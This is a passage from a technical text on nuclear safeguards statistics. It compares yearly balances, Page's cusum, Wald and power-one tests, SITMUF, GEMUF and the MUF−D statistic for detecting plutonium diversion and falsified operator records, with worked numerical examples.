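Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin (2012), in *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems*, found similar results on a larger scale when they simulated a reprocessing area with seven tanks. They compared three ten-day balances with a set of 19 statistics that also covered individual tanks, waste and hold-up, using a false alarm probability of 5% per 30 days. For a very large loss spread over all the tanks, the three balances alone had a 95% chance of detection, and the full set had 32%. For a loss of about 3%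 of throughput from one tank, the balances had a 50% chance and the full set 85%. Readings from that tank alone, taken while its contents were at rest, had a 99% chance, but an inspector would have to know which tank to watch.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns only whether the inspector detects a loss by the end of the period. If a state takes 8 kg of separated plutonium in January, a yearly test cannot reveal it until December, although the IAEA aims to detect such a loss within one month. Avenhaus and colleagues describe a conflict between testing as late as possible, which the inspector should do for a high probability of detection, and testing intermediate balances to detect a loss early. They know of no test that is best for speed as the Neyman-Pearson test is best for detection probability.

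They also examined a compromise in which the inspector tests the running total of MUF after every balance. For losses at least as large as the yearly threshold, the guaranteed detection probability is highest when the inspector uses the whole false alarm allowance on the last test. This is the same as the yearly test, so allowing any earlier decision lowers the worst-case detection probability.

An inspectorate can shorten the reference period, and the theorem still applies. If detection has to come within three months, the best test sums the material unaccounted for over the quarter, and monthly balances within the quarter do not raise the guaranteed chance of detection. In the model plant, the quarterly tests have a 42% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, however the state spreads it within one quarter. They are weaker against a loss that continues into the following quarters.

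Yearly tests have the same weakness at the turn of the year. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a loss of 3.3σ, which a yearly test would detect with 95% probability if it fell within one year. In the example, the state takes the material evenly from month 7 of one year to month 6 of the next. Each yearly balance then contains a loss of 1.65σ, equal to the threshold, and has a 50% chance of setting off an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is 75%. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the state takes the whole amount within the reference period. Sequential tests, which have no fixed end date, are partly an attempt to address this weakness.

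Monthly balances also narrow the search after an alarm. If the yearly MUF is too high, investigators have to search the whole plant and twelve months of records, whereas an alarm in the March balance for one area leaves them far fewer batches, vessels and people to check. Burr and colleagues list better models of measurement error as another advantage of frequent balances, since twelve results a year show more about a plant's errors than one does.

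The worst pattern may also be impractical for the state. Taking 0.67 kg every month requires twelve removals, and a camera or an employee might notice any of them. Some material is accessible only when workers open a vessel for maintenance, and a state in a hurry to build a weapon may not want to wait a year. If these constraints rule out the slow patterns, the guarantee of the yearly sum becomes less valuable relative to the monthly tests' 80% chance of detecting an abrupt loss.

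Inspectors also have a strategic reason to keep monthly tests. If they tested only the yearly sum, a state would face the same 26% risk of detection whether it took 8 kg in a week or over twelve months, so it would have no reason to go slowly. Monthly tests make taking the material quickly riskier and push the state towards taking it slowly, which requires more removals.

An inspector can use both kinds of test by dividing the false alarm allowance between them. With 2.5% for the yearly sum and 2.5% for the twelve monthly tests together, an inspector at the model plant would have roughly a 75% chance of detecting 8 kg taken in one month and a 20% chance of detecting 8 kg spread evenly over the year. Compared with using the yearly test alone, this lowers the chance of detecting the slow loss by about 6 percentage points and raises the chance of detecting the abrupt loss by almost 50.

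## Sequential tests for small repeated losses

Statisticians designed sequential tests to detect small repeated losses, including those that span two accounting years. After each balance, the inspector updates a figure that combines the new result with earlier ones, then either raises an alarm or waits for the next balance.

### Balances from a running plant

The data come from near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator measures the solution in each tank while the plant keeps running. Burr and colleagues describe the shortcuts this requires. Pressure probes in the tanks give the volume every few seconds, but measuring the plutonium concentration takes much longer. At Thorp, the operator therefore closed full balances less often than weekly and drew up rough ones about once a day. For the rough balances, it inferred the concentration from the density of the solution. Few plants have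 instruments on every vessel, so operators use engineering estimates for material they can't measure.

An inferred concentration also makes theft easier to hide, because a thief could replace the stolen solution with another liquid of the same density without changing the rough balance.

### Run length and yearly false alarms

Testing every balance at the 5% level causes more false alarms the more often the plant closes its books. When nothing is missing, independent weekly balances produce about 2.6 false alarms a year, and daily ones about 18. *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems* (Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues, 1982) therefore requires any method to control the overall false alarm rate.

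If the inspector again limits the false alarm probability for the whole year to 5%, each of the 52 weekly tests can have only about 0.1%, which puts the threshold at 3.1σ.

The alternative is the average run length, the average number of balances until an alarm. It should be long when no material is missing and short when some is. If the tests are independent and each has a false alarm probability α, the first false alarm comes at balance i with probability α(1 − α)^(i−1), and the average run length is 1/α. This is 20 balances when α is 5% and about 1,000 when α is 0.1%. With weekly balances, 1,000 balances take about twenty years.

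Avenhaus and colleagues explain why safeguards needs both measures. Most tests that continue indefinitely eventually raise a false alarm, so their total false alarm probability is 1, and of the two measures only the average run length helps in setting a threshold. But an inspectorate has to report to governments at regular intervals, so it needs a test with an end date. The usual compromise is a truncated test, which runs for a fixed number of balances with a fixed false alarm probability for the whole run. The test can raise an alarm at any balance, but the inspector can conclude that nothing is missing only after the last one.

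### Single balances and running totals

The simplest procedure compares each MUF with a threshold, such as 3.1σ, without using earlier values. Quality engineers call it a Shewhart test.

The CUMUF test uses the cumulative MUF instead:

Cᵢ = MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUFᵢ, with an alarm if Cᵢ > sᵢ

The inspector usually sets sᵢ at the same multiple of the standard deviation of Cᵢ for every balance. Successive totals overlap, so there is no simple formula for the multiple, and statisticians find it by simulation. For twelve independent balances and a yearly false alarm probability of 5%, it is about 2.3. In the model plant with monthly recalibration, this raises the threshold on the year's total from 13.3 kg to 18.6 kg, but it allows the inspector to raise an alarm before December.

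The running total estimates how much material has gone missing so far, but old errors stay in it. By November its standard deviation is 7.7 kg, even if the state only begins to take material that month.

### Page's test by hand

The British statistician E. S. Page published a test in 1954 that discards old results when they show no sign of a loss. It is also known as the cusum test, for cumulative sum. The inspector divides each MUF by its standard deviation to get x, starts with S = 0 and after every balance calculates

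S = max(0, S + x − k), with an alarm if S > h

Subtracting k each time pulls S back towards zero when nothing is missing. Because S cannot fall below zero, an apparent gain in spring cannot offset a loss in autumn. Bourazas (2026) states in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the shift the user wants to detect. A larger h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower.

The invented series below has k = 0.5, suited to a loss of one standard deviation per balance, and h = 4.

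| Balance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −1.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Previous S + x − k | −0.2 | −2.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

At the ninth balance S exceeds 4 and the test raises an alarm. No single value is above 1.8, so a threshold on individual balances would not have triggered one. The running total is 6.2, or 2.1 times its standard deviation of 3, which is below the CUMUF threshold of 2.3 standard deviations. The total is this low because of the apparent gain in the second balance.

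S was last at zero after the second balance, so the loss probably began around the third. The seven values since then average 1.1σ. In the model plant, where a monthly balance has a σMUF of 2.33 kg, that would be a loss of 2.6 kg a month, or 18 kg in all. This estimate is probably too high, because an alarm is most likely when measurement errors add to the apparent loss.

With these settings, Page's test gives a false alarm on average once in about 336 balances, or 28 years of monthly balances. A threshold of 2.75σ on single balances gives false alarms at the same average rate. The table compares the two tests in the model plant for a steady loss that begins when S is zero.

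| Loss per month | Page's test: months to alarm | Plutonium gone by then | Single threshold: months to alarm | Plutonium gone by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 kg (0.5σ) | 27 | 31 kg | 82 | 95 kg |
| 2.3 kg (1σ) | 8.4 | 20 kg | 25 | 58 kg |
| 4.7 kg (2σ) | 3.3 | 16 kg | 4.4 | 21 kg |
| 7.0 kg (3σ) | 2.2 | 15 kg | 1.7 | 12 kg |

Page's test is about three times as fast for the two smaller losses and slightly slower for the largest. A joint Page's test therefore runs two versions at once, one with a large k for abrupt losses and one with a small k for protracted ones. But in every row, the state has taken more than one significant quantity (8 kg) on average before the alarm.

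### Wald's test and power-one tests

Page's test is closely related to the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. Wald's test compares two explanations: either nothing is missing, or every balance contains a loss of μ standard deviations. After each balance, the inspector updates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

Λ = previous Λ + μx − μ²/2

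The test signals a loss if Λ reaches ln[(1 − β)/α] and concludes that nothing is missing if Λ falls to ln[β/(1 − α)], where β is the chance of missing the loss. While Λ is between these limits, the inspector waits for another balance. With μ = 1 and both error probabilities at 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94, and each balance adds x − 0.5, as in the worked example.

In that series Λ falls to −2.5 after the second balance and has climbed only to 1.7 by the ninth, so the test is still undecided. If the second value had been a little lower, the test would have ended with a finding of no loss just before the loss began. Page's test avoids this because it is in effect a series of Wald tests with the lower limit at zero, with a new test starting each time the last one ends there. *Sequential Tests for Near-Real-Time Accounting* (Cobb, 1981) was among the first papers to adapt sequential hypothesis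 tests to plant accounts.

Avenhaus and colleagues wrote in 1985 that no known test gave the shortest expected delay for a given run length between false alarms. Yılmaz, Hou and Hero (2016), in *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations*, cite a later result that a cusum of log-likelihood ratios minimizes the worst-case expected delay if the user knows the distribution of the data both before and after the change. An inspector does not know the distribution after the change, because it depends on how much the state takes each time.

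Power-one tests can run forever with a total false alarm probability below 1. The version in the Karlsruhe study by Avenhaus and colleagues adds up standardized values and raises an alarm when the sum after i balances exceeds

bᵢ = √[(i + m)(ln(i/m + 1) − 2 ln α)]

Here α is the false alarm probability for the whole infinite sequence, and m determines how the false alarms are distributed over time. A steady loss makes the sum grow in proportion to i, while bᵢ grows only slightly faster than the square root of i. The sum therefore eventually crosses the limit, so the test detects any steady loss with probability 1, which gives the test its name. Detection can be slow, however. With α at 5% and m = 10, the expected sum crosses the limit after about 13 balances if the loss is 1σ per balance, but after about 240 if it is 0.2σ, which is more than four and a half years of weekly balances.

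### Making the balances independent

The formulas for Page's, Wald's and power-one tests assume independent values of x. Real balances are correlated, because neighbours share an inventory and a calibration error can affect all of them. The usual remedy is to predict each balance from the earlier ones, on the assumption that nothing is missing, and to test only the part that the prediction does not explain:

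rᵢ = MUFᵢ − (expected MUFᵢ, given MUF₁ to MUFᵢ₋₁)

Dividing rᵢ by its standard deviation gives the standardized, independently transformed MUF, or SITMUF.

Suppose each balance at a plant has a variance of 2.25 kg² and neighbouring balances have a covariance of −1 kg². If the first MUF is +3 kg, the operator probably measured the closing inventory too low, so the expected value of the second MUF is 3 × (−1/2.25) = −1.3 kg. If the second MUF is zero, r₂ is +1.3 kg. Its standard deviation is also 1.3 kg, so the SITMUF value is about 1 even though the MUF is zero.

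Avenhaus and colleagues trace the method to K. B. Stewart, who in 1958 was working on a different problem, how to find the best opening inventory figure for the next period. He took a weighted average of the book inventory and the measured inventory, giving more weight to the more precise one. The resulting balances turned out to be uncorrelated. Two decades later, other statisticians derived the same transformation using a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for updating predictions.

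A shared calibration error makes the correlations positive, and the prediction then moves towards the average of the earlier balances. If a calibration error adds 2 kg to every balance, after enough balances the prediction is about 2 kg and the error largely disappears from r. But a loss of 1 kg in every balance since the start disappears in the same way.

Burr and Hamada call Page's test on SITMUF values the most commonly used sequential test in safeguards. Shoman documents that Sandia's MAPIT program also offers this test.

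### Estimating the loss pattern from the data

The most powerful test for a known loss pattern weights the balances according to that pattern, which the inspector does not know. GEMUF, the subject of a report by Seifert (1987), *Der GEMUF-Test und Fragen zur Near-Real-Time-Accountancy*, uses the balances themselves as an estimate of it. The estimate is unbiased, since the expected value of each MUF equals the loss in that period. If M is the column of balances so far and V their covariance matrix, the test statistic is

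G = MᵀV⁻¹M

with an alarm when G exceeds a threshold found by simulation.

For independent standardized values, G is the sum of their squares. In the worked example, it is 13.6 after nine balances. The average with nothing missing is 9, and the 5% threshold for even a single test is 16.9, so GEMUF gives no alarm. Squaring removes the signs, so the test does not use the fact that the last seven values were all positive.

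GEMUF suits irregular, unanticipated losses, but this generality makes it less likely to detect some patterns of loss than a more specific test. If the inspector of the model plant applied it once to the twelve monthly balances at the end of the year, it would have a 59% chance of detecting 8 kg taken in one month and an 8% chance if the state spread the loss evenly. With separate monthly thresholds, the chances are 80% and 11%.

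### Sixty balances at a 1,000-tonne plant

In the fullest published comparison, the Karlsruhe study, Avenhaus and colleagues modelled a plant that reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing 10 tonnes of plutonium, and holds about 450 kg of plutonium in its vessels at any time. The operator closes a balance every five working days, and the tests run for 60 balances with a total false alarm probability of 5%. Nobody recalibrates the instruments in that time. The σMUF is 4 kg for a single balance and 154 kg for the sum of all 60, almost entirely because of systematic errors.

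The table gives the chance of detection by the sixtieth balance. "Transformed" means that the test uses the independent values rᵢ, in some cases standardized.

| Loss | Best test for that pattern | CUMUF | Page's test, original MUF | Single threshold, transformed | Page's test, transformed | Power-one, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg over balances 1–40 | >99% | 12% | 9% | 39% | >99% | 79% |
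| 50 kg over balances 11–50 | >99% | 7% | 9% | 25% | 96% | 89% |
| 50 kg over balances 10–15 and 35–40 | >99% | 9% | 9% | >99% | >99% | 98% |
| 50 kg over every fifth balance, 11–46 | >99% | 6% | 9% | 62% | 95% | 81% |
| 50 kg, nearly evenly over all 60 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 500 kg, nearly evenly over all 60 | 94% | 90% | 94% | 22% | 26% | 50% |

Page's test on transformed values is the best practical test in the first four rows and close to useless in the fifth. Calibration errors shift every balance by the same amount, about 2.6 kg up or down. If the state steals during only some balances, the loss stands out against the others. If it steals during all of them, the inspector has no balances without theft for comparison, and a loss of 0.8 kg per balance looks like a slightly different calibration error.

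Tests on the original MUF values have the opposite strengths. They come close to the best achievable result against an even loss, as expected from the theorem that the plain sum is the best defence against the worst pattern. But the sum also contains the full calibration error, so a loss of 50 kg barely raises the chance of an alarm, however the state takes it. Avenhaus and colleagues set k to zero in this version of Page's test, which makes it behave much like the running total. No test is best against every loss pattern, because each pattern has its own best weights.

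The delay before an alarm also depends on having balances without theft for comparison. When the state took 50 kg in two short blocks, the tests on transformed values raised an alarm within about five balances of the first theft, on average. When it took the same amount steadily from balance 21 onwards, Page's test needed about ten balances. When the theft began at balance 1 and stopped at balance 40, the average alarm came at about balance 50, because the loss resembled a calibration error until it stopped.

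Avenhaus and colleagues recommend running two tests, one on cumulative MUF and one on transformed values, and dividing the false alarm allowance between them. They warn that running every available test would produce too many false alarms. They correctly conclude that the pair covers most of the patterns they considered, but all the patterns they agreed on in advance leave at least 20 of the 60 balances free of loss. A state that spread the theft of 50 kg, or six significant quantities, over all 60 balances instead of 40 would cut the chance of detection from over 99% to at most 9%.

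More frequent calibration would improve detection more than a better test would. If the operator recalibrated after every balance, and systematic errors in the inventories were negligible, the standard deviation of the sum would fall from 154 kg to 20.8 kg. A test of the sum would then have a 78% chance of detecting a loss of 50 kg, however the state spread it.

In 2013, Burr and Hamada again compared a yearly test of cumulative MUF with more frequent single-threshold tests and joint Page's tests, using both original and transformed values, over one and two years. They distinguish period-driven testing, which leads to a decision on fixed dates, from data-driven testing, which allows a decision whenever the data justify one. They consider the data-driven approach appropriate for near-real-time accountancy.

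The ranking of the tests also depends on the plant. Beedgen (1986), in *The Influence of Different Measurement Structures on NRTA Test Procedures*, found that the sensitivity of three sequential tests changed with the measurement model. An inspectorate therefore has to work out the covariance matrix for the plant it is inspecting and use it to simulate the candidate tests. Emeigh, Kern and Goldman (1985), in *Sequential Test Procedures for Inventory Differences*, did this with Page's and power-one tests for part of a uranium conversion process, and statisticians did it in 1995 with eight tests and the flows expected at Rokkasho. Even after simulation, the inspectorate has to choose between sensitivity and speed. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* gives average run lengths for the common tests but does not pick a best one, on the ground that no procedure can be both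 the most sensitive and the fastest.

### When the covariance matrix is wrong

Every threshold in these tests comes from the covariance matrix, which statisticians calculate from estimated measurement errors. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the calculated one, the average run length between false alarms for Page's test with k = 0.5 and h = 4 falls from 336 balances to about 110. With monthly balances, that is one false alarm in nine years instead of one in 28. An overlooked calibration error that adds half a standard deviation to every value is worse, because the test will then raise an alarm after about 27 balances on average with nothing missing.

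Seifert (1990), in *Application of Near Real Time Accountancy to Nuclear Material Balance Data*, shows that the matrix can determine whether the tests raise an alarm. The data were 20 balances from a campaign at the small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, tested with a false alarm probability of 5%. Seifert estimated the inventory error in two ways. Repeated measurements of the same inventory, while nothing moved in or out, gave a random error of 3.3%. A calculation from target values and average tank contents gave 1.56% random and 0.86% systematic error. CUMUF, Page's test and GEMUF all stayed below their thresholds with the larger error, but all three raised alarms with the smaller one: CUMUF in the second and fourth periods, Page's test from the fifteenth on, and GEMUF in every period except the first.

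Seifert blamed the calculation, which treated the whole plant as a single vessel, and reported that a more detailed model fitted the data. This explanation is plausible, and the repeated measurements support it. But an operator would also give this explanation after a theft, and enlarging the error model until the alarms stop would also hide a real loss. Seifert concluded more cautiously that the tests can check a measurement model if one may assume that nothing was missing.

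Burr and Hamada (2014) found that Page's test on SITMUF values is robust to modest errors in the matrix on average across many idealized plants, but not necessarily at any particular plant, so the average is of little use to an inspector responsible for only one. Presumably, plants with overestimated errors offset those with underestimated ones in the average.

Burr and Hamada propose using Bayesian updating to improve the matrix with the plant's own balances. They start with estimates of the standard deviations of the random and systematic errors in inventories and in transfers. Each of these four estimates has an uncertainty of about 15%. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the combinations of standard deviations that best explain the balances from a training period. They simulated training sets equivalent to 4, 8 and 20 years of monthly balances, 500 times each, with initial estimates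 that were either correct or 25% too low. The improved estimates brought the actual false alarm rates closer to the intended ones.

Systematic errors are the hardest to estimate in this way, because a plant that recalibrates once a year produces only one new value a year. A standard deviation estimated from four such values is uncertain by about 35%, and one from twenty values by about 16%. An initial estimate good to 15% is therefore about as precise as one based on roughly twenty years of balances. The training period must also be free of losses. If a state took a little material in every balance period, the updating would increase the estimated systematic error and raise the thresholds for later years.

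### Detectors that learn from data

Some researchers have tried to learn from past data what normal balances look like, instead of using the covariance matrix, because the chance of detecting a protracted loss was low. They have used smoothing, time-series models and a neural network, the last in a 1996 paper by Hamburg, Booth and Weinroth that Burr and Hamada cite.

Burr and Hamada applied the same joint Page's test to SITMUF values and to the residuals from smoothing or time-series models, and SITMUF did better, as they expected. If the errors are normal and their covariance matrix is known, no learned detector can outperform the Neyman-Pearson test for a given loss pattern. A learned detector can do better only if the error model is wrong or if it has other data to work with. Burr and Hamada think a protracted loss is hard to detect.

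Yılmaz and colleagues instead used two measurements that an observer can record from outside an enrichment plant, the time between shipments and the plant's average power consumption. They simulated a plant that secretly makes 1 kg of highly enriched uranium during about one shipment in five. Their detector first sorts 1,000 shipments known to be innocent into clusters, which correspond to different customers' orders, and then runs a cusum on departures from those patterns. Over 1,000 trials, it was the only one of four methods to detect the diversion with a reasonable delay. The other three, two of them also cusums, analysed time and power separately.

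Much of its advantage seems to come from physics, because the secret production raises the energy used for a shipment (power multiplied by time) by more than six times the normal scatter in that energy. The training requirement is also unrealistic, since 1,000 innocent shipments would take about 90 years at the simulated average of one every 33 days.

Burr and colleagues, who combine material balances with readings from individual tanks, acknowledge another limit of pattern recognition. Strictly speaking, their method has a high detection probability only for abrupt losses and for diversion routes the analyst specified in advance.

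## Testing when the operator's records may be false

All these tests rely on MUF, which the inspector calculates from the operator's figures. A state that takes 8 kg of plutonium can alter those figures until the balance closes. It can overstate what is left in the store or what went out as product and waste, or understate what came in. MUF is then close to zero apart from measurement error, and no test on MUF will reveal the loss, however often the plant calculates a balance. Inspectors therefore have to remeasure some of the items.

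### The difference statistic

The IAEA manual gives the example of a plant that starts with 1,000 units, receives 500, ships 800 and should have 700 left. The state removes 100, so only 600 remain. The table ignores measurement error and assumes that the inspector checks everything.

| What the state records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Closing inventory of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
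| 20 units too many in shipments, 30 too many in closing inventory | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| 100 units too few in opening inventory | 0 | −100 | 100 |

In the first row, the state diverts material into MUF. In the second and fourth, it hides the whole loss behind false records, and in the third it uses both methods.

D, the difference statistic, estimates how far the operator's figures have shifted MUF. The inspector sorts the items into strata, which are groups of similar items, and measures a random sample from each. For stratum k, with N_k items,

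D_k = N_k × average of (operator's value − inspector's value)

D is the sum of D_k over the opening inventory and receipts, minus the sum over shipments and the closing inventory. Suppose a store holds forty cans at the end of the period, and the operator has overstated each by 0.2 kg. The inspector measures ten of them and finds an average difference of 0.2 kg, which scales up to 8 kg for all forty. The cans belong to the closing inventory, so D is −8 kg.

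Subtracting D_k from the operator's total for a stratum gives the inspector's estimate of that total. MUF − D is therefore the balance calculated with the inspector's estimates in place of all the operator's totals. It reflects the whole loss, whichever route the state uses, but only if the inspector can examine the items with false entries. If the state withholds a container from inspection, neither MUF nor D will reveal what is missing from it.

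### Whose errors remain

For one stratum of N items, of which the inspector measures n, the variance is

Var(MUF − D) = N²(c² + s_I²) + (N²/n)r_I² + N(N/n − 1)r_O²

Here s_I and r_I are the standard deviations of the inspector's systematic and random errors for one item, in kilograms, and r_O is that of the operator's random error. The systematic error that both parties share, for example because they use the same sampling equipment, has standard deviation c. The operator's own systematic error does not appear because it shifts MUF and D by the same amount and cancels. If the inspector measures every item, the last term is zero and the operator's measurements do not affect the result.

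The manual also gives a shortcut for a whole plant, Var(MUF − D) = Var(D) − Var(MUF) + 2V₀, where V₀ is the variance from shared systematic errors. In its mixed-oxide plant, Var(D) is 27.3 kg², Var(MUF) is 10.7 kg² and V₀ is 2.2 kg², so Var(MUF − D) is 21.0 kg². It has three components:

| Source | Variance (kg²) |
|---|---|
| Inspector's systematic errors | 15.9 |
| Shared systematic errors in sampling | 2.2 |
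| Random errors of both parties | 2.9 |

The standard deviation of MUF − D is 4.6 kg, compared with 3.3 kg for MUF. Measuring more items would reduce only the random component, so it could not bring the standard deviation of MUF − D below 4.3 kg.

The difference can be larger at a reprocessing plant. Suppose an inspector at the model plant measures every batch, using the hybrid K-edge method for the input and isotope dilution for the output, but relies on the operator's tanks and sampling equipment. At the 2022 target values, MUF − D has a standard deviation of about 45 kg, compared with 27 kg for MUF. With a false alarm probability of 5%, the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg is then 7%.

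### Splitting 8 kg between the two routes

Suppose the state takes 8 kg from the mixed-oxide plant. It leaves 3 kg of the shortfall in MUF and hides 5 kg by overstating the contents of every can in a store by the same small amount. The expected values are then 3 kg for MUF, −5 kg for D and 8 kg for MUF − D.

An inspector can test MUF − D alone, or test MUF and D separately and raise an alarm if MUF is too high or D is too far below zero. The table gives the detection probabilities for this split and for the two extremes. The false alarm probability is 5% in each column, divided equally between the two tests when they are run separately.

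| Left in MUF | Hidden by false records | MUF test only | D test only | Separate tests of MUF and D | MUF − D test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 0 | 79% | 5% | 70% | 54% |
| 3 kg | 5 kg | 23% | 25% | 30% | 54% |
| 0 | 8 kg | 5% | 45% | 36% | 54% |

The split is close to the state's best choice against separate tests. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, found that a state facing two such tests should divide the loss roughly in proportion to the standard deviations of MUF and D, which are 3.3 and 5.2 kg in this plant. Each test then has to detect a loss of only about one standard deviation, whereas MUF − D contains the full 8 kg.

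The manual covers a range of possible splits for the same plant, with a false alarm probability of 2.5%. Across these splits, the lowest probability of detecting an 8 kg loss was 41% with MUF − D and 23% with separate tests. For a loss of 1,500 kg of uranium at the manual's uranium fuel plant, with a 5% false alarm probability, these probabilities were 93% and 90%. The choice of test matters much less when the loss is large compared with the measurement errors.

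### The inspection game

*Verification of Nuclear Material Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu, 1980) treats an inspection as a zero-sum game in which the inspector's payoff is the probability of detection. The false alarm probability and the inspection budget are fixed. The inspector chooses the test and how many items to measure in each class. The state chooses how much diverted material to leave in MUF, how much to hide with false records and where to hide it. As with the yearly sum of MUF, the inspector looks for the choice that gives the highest probability of detection against the state's best response.

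If the state falsifies the record of every item in a class by the same amount, the game has an exact solution. The inspector should make each class's sample size proportional to the number of items in the class and to the random error of the comparison, and inversely proportional to the square root of the cost of a measurement. If a measurement costs four times as much in one of two otherwise identical classes, the inspector should take half as many measurements in that class.

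The best test for a single balance period follows from the argument used for monthly balances, with −D and MUF taking the place of the months. When the parties share no errors, the covariance of MUF and D equals Var(MUF). The row sums of the covariance matrix are therefore Var(D) − Var(MUF) for −D and zero for MUF. The state should divide the loss in proportion to the row sums, so it should hide everything behind false records. The inspector's best reply gives −D and MUF equal weight, which is the MUF − D test. Its detection probability for a loss L is

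Φ(L/√(Var(D) − Var(MUF)) − k)

The inspector cannot ignore MUF, even though the state's best plan leaves nothing in it. If the inspector tested only D, the state would leave the whole loss in MUF, and the D test would detect the loss no more often than it raises false alarms.

The first row of the table shows that separate tests can do better when the state chooses a poor strategy. Avenhaus and colleagues prove that this can happen when Var(D) is more than twice Var(MUF). If there are no shared errors, the inspector's corrected balance also becomes less precise than the operator's own above this threshold. Below it, they found only cases in which MUF − D did better.

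They also note that MUF − D does not depend on the operator's systematic error, so the operator gains nothing by exaggerating that error. However, they recognise that the operator may test MUF for its own purposes and get a different answer from the inspector's. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic favour separate tests because the inspector can see at once whether the discrepancy is in the balance or in the records. An inspector could keep most of that advantage by using MUF − D to decide whether to raise an alarm and then looking at MUF and D separately to decide where to search.

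### A few large falsifications

A state may prefer to falsify a few items heavily. If it empties four of the forty cans, each of which should hold 2 kg, and the inspector measures ten, D depends on how many of the empty ones are in the sample. Ignoring measurement error, D has a 30% chance of being zero, a 44% chance of being −8 kg and a 26% chance of being −16 kg or lower. The average is still −8 kg, but the distribution is far from normal.

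*Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that falsification inflates the standard deviations of both D and MUF − D in this way. A planner who uses the standard deviations for honest records and assumes normality can greatly overestimate the probability of detection. The IAEA manual allows for the effect by multiplying the random variance of D by a factor of up to four, and describes the formula for the factor as an assumption. By 1980 nobody had derived the best test for this case, and Avenhaus and colleagues used D because it seemed reasonable.

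Inspectors have a simpler defence against empty cans, which is to check a sample with an instrument just good enough to notice a large discrepancy. If each of N items should hold x kg, and the inspector accepts a probability β of missing a total loss of M kg, the approximate sample size is

n = N(1 − β^(x/M))

For the forty cans, with M at 8 kg and β at 5%, the inspector needs to check 22. If the state empties only two cans and obtains the other 4 kg another way, the chance of missing both is about √0.05, or 22%. The inspector needs both this check and MUF − D because the state can combine large and small falsifications.

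The theory is less complete for material in motion. Cans in a store stay there until the inspector has finished, but a batch of solution moves on into the process, so the inspector has to decide whether to measure each batch as it arrives. If the state has decided in advance which batch records to falsify, the results resemble those for a store. If it also decides batch by batch, Avenhaus and colleagues knew of no satisfactory theory for more than one class of material.

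### From one period to a sequence

False records are harder to maintain over several periods. Suppose the state takes 8 kg in January and overstates the amount in the store by 8 kg at the end of the month. The false figure is also February's opening inventory. If the state records the true amount at the end of February, the 8 kg appears as a loss in February's MUF. To prevent that, it has to overstate the amount again, which gives inspectors another chance to measure the cans.

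Avenhaus and Leitner (1983), in *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data*, took this need for consistency into account and found that MUF − D is no longer the best test for a sequence of periods. The best test combines MUF and D with weights that depend on their variances. Jaech, who helped to write the IAEA manual, had introduced this combination some years earlier as the Z statistic.

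Equal weights are best for a single period because they counter the state's best split. If the need for consistency rules out some splits, a different weighting can presumably guarantee a higher chance of detection. In a single period at the mixed-oxide plant, subtracting only 31% of D from MUF reduces the standard deviation from 4.6 kg to 2.8 kg, the smallest possible. The chance of detecting 8 kg left in MUF rises from 54% to 88%. But the chance of detecting 8 kg hidden by small falsifications falls to 22%, so the best weights depend on which splits the state can still use.

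Avenhaus and Leitner considered the result important for near-real-time accountancy because an inspectorate needs to know the most powerful test to judge how much detection probability it gives up for speed.

### Alarms on single items

Inspectors also test each pair of measurements separately. They calculate the relative difference

d = (operator's value − inspector's value) / operator's value

and raise an alarm if it is more than k times its standard deviation in either direction. The standard deviation includes the random and systematic errors of both parties. According to Burr and colleagues, inspectors commonly set k at 3, which gives a false alarm probability of about 0.3% per item if the standard deviation is correct. The test suits large falsifications. If the state overstates every item by one standard deviation, only about 2% of the items set off an alarm, and inspectors need D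 to reveal the pattern.

The inspector has to estimate the standard deviation from pairs measured at earlier inspections. If there are few pairs, the estimate may well be too low, which raises the false alarm probability, as it does for MUF.

Burr and colleagues considered a one-sided test based on three past inspections with ten pairs each. They calculated that if random and systematic errors are of equal size, the usual k of 1.65 has only a 38% chance of keeping the false alarm rate at 5% or less.

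The remedy is a tolerance interval, which contains a stated share of future values with a stated confidence. A confidence interval, by contrast, covers a fixed quantity such as the average. To be 99% confident that the false alarm rate does not exceed 5%, the inspector needs a larger k:

| Systematic error relative to random error | k required |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.52 |
| Equal | 2.94 |
| Four times | 4.23 |

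Thirty independent measurements would also require a k of 2.52, so grouping the pairs into three inspections makes little difference when the systematic error is small. When the systematic error dominates, the inspector in effect has only three observations of it. The inspector does not know the ratio of the two errors either, and has to use approximate methods to choose k.

For a one-sided test with this little history, the customary k of 3 thus guarantees a false alarm rate of about 5% only if the systematic error is no larger than the random error. A higher k also makes real falsifications harder to detect. If the estimated standard deviation is correct, the chance that an overstatement of three standard deviations on one item sets off an alarm is 91% with k at 1.65, 52% at 2.94 and 11% at 4.23.

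These multipliers assume normally distributed errors. An inspector who makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution could use the range between the smallest and largest past differences as the interval. To be 99% confident that this range covers 95% of future values, the inspector would need data from 130 inspection periods, or 130 years at one inspection a year. Burr and colleagues consider collecting data from that many periods impractical.

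## Balances that did not close at real plants

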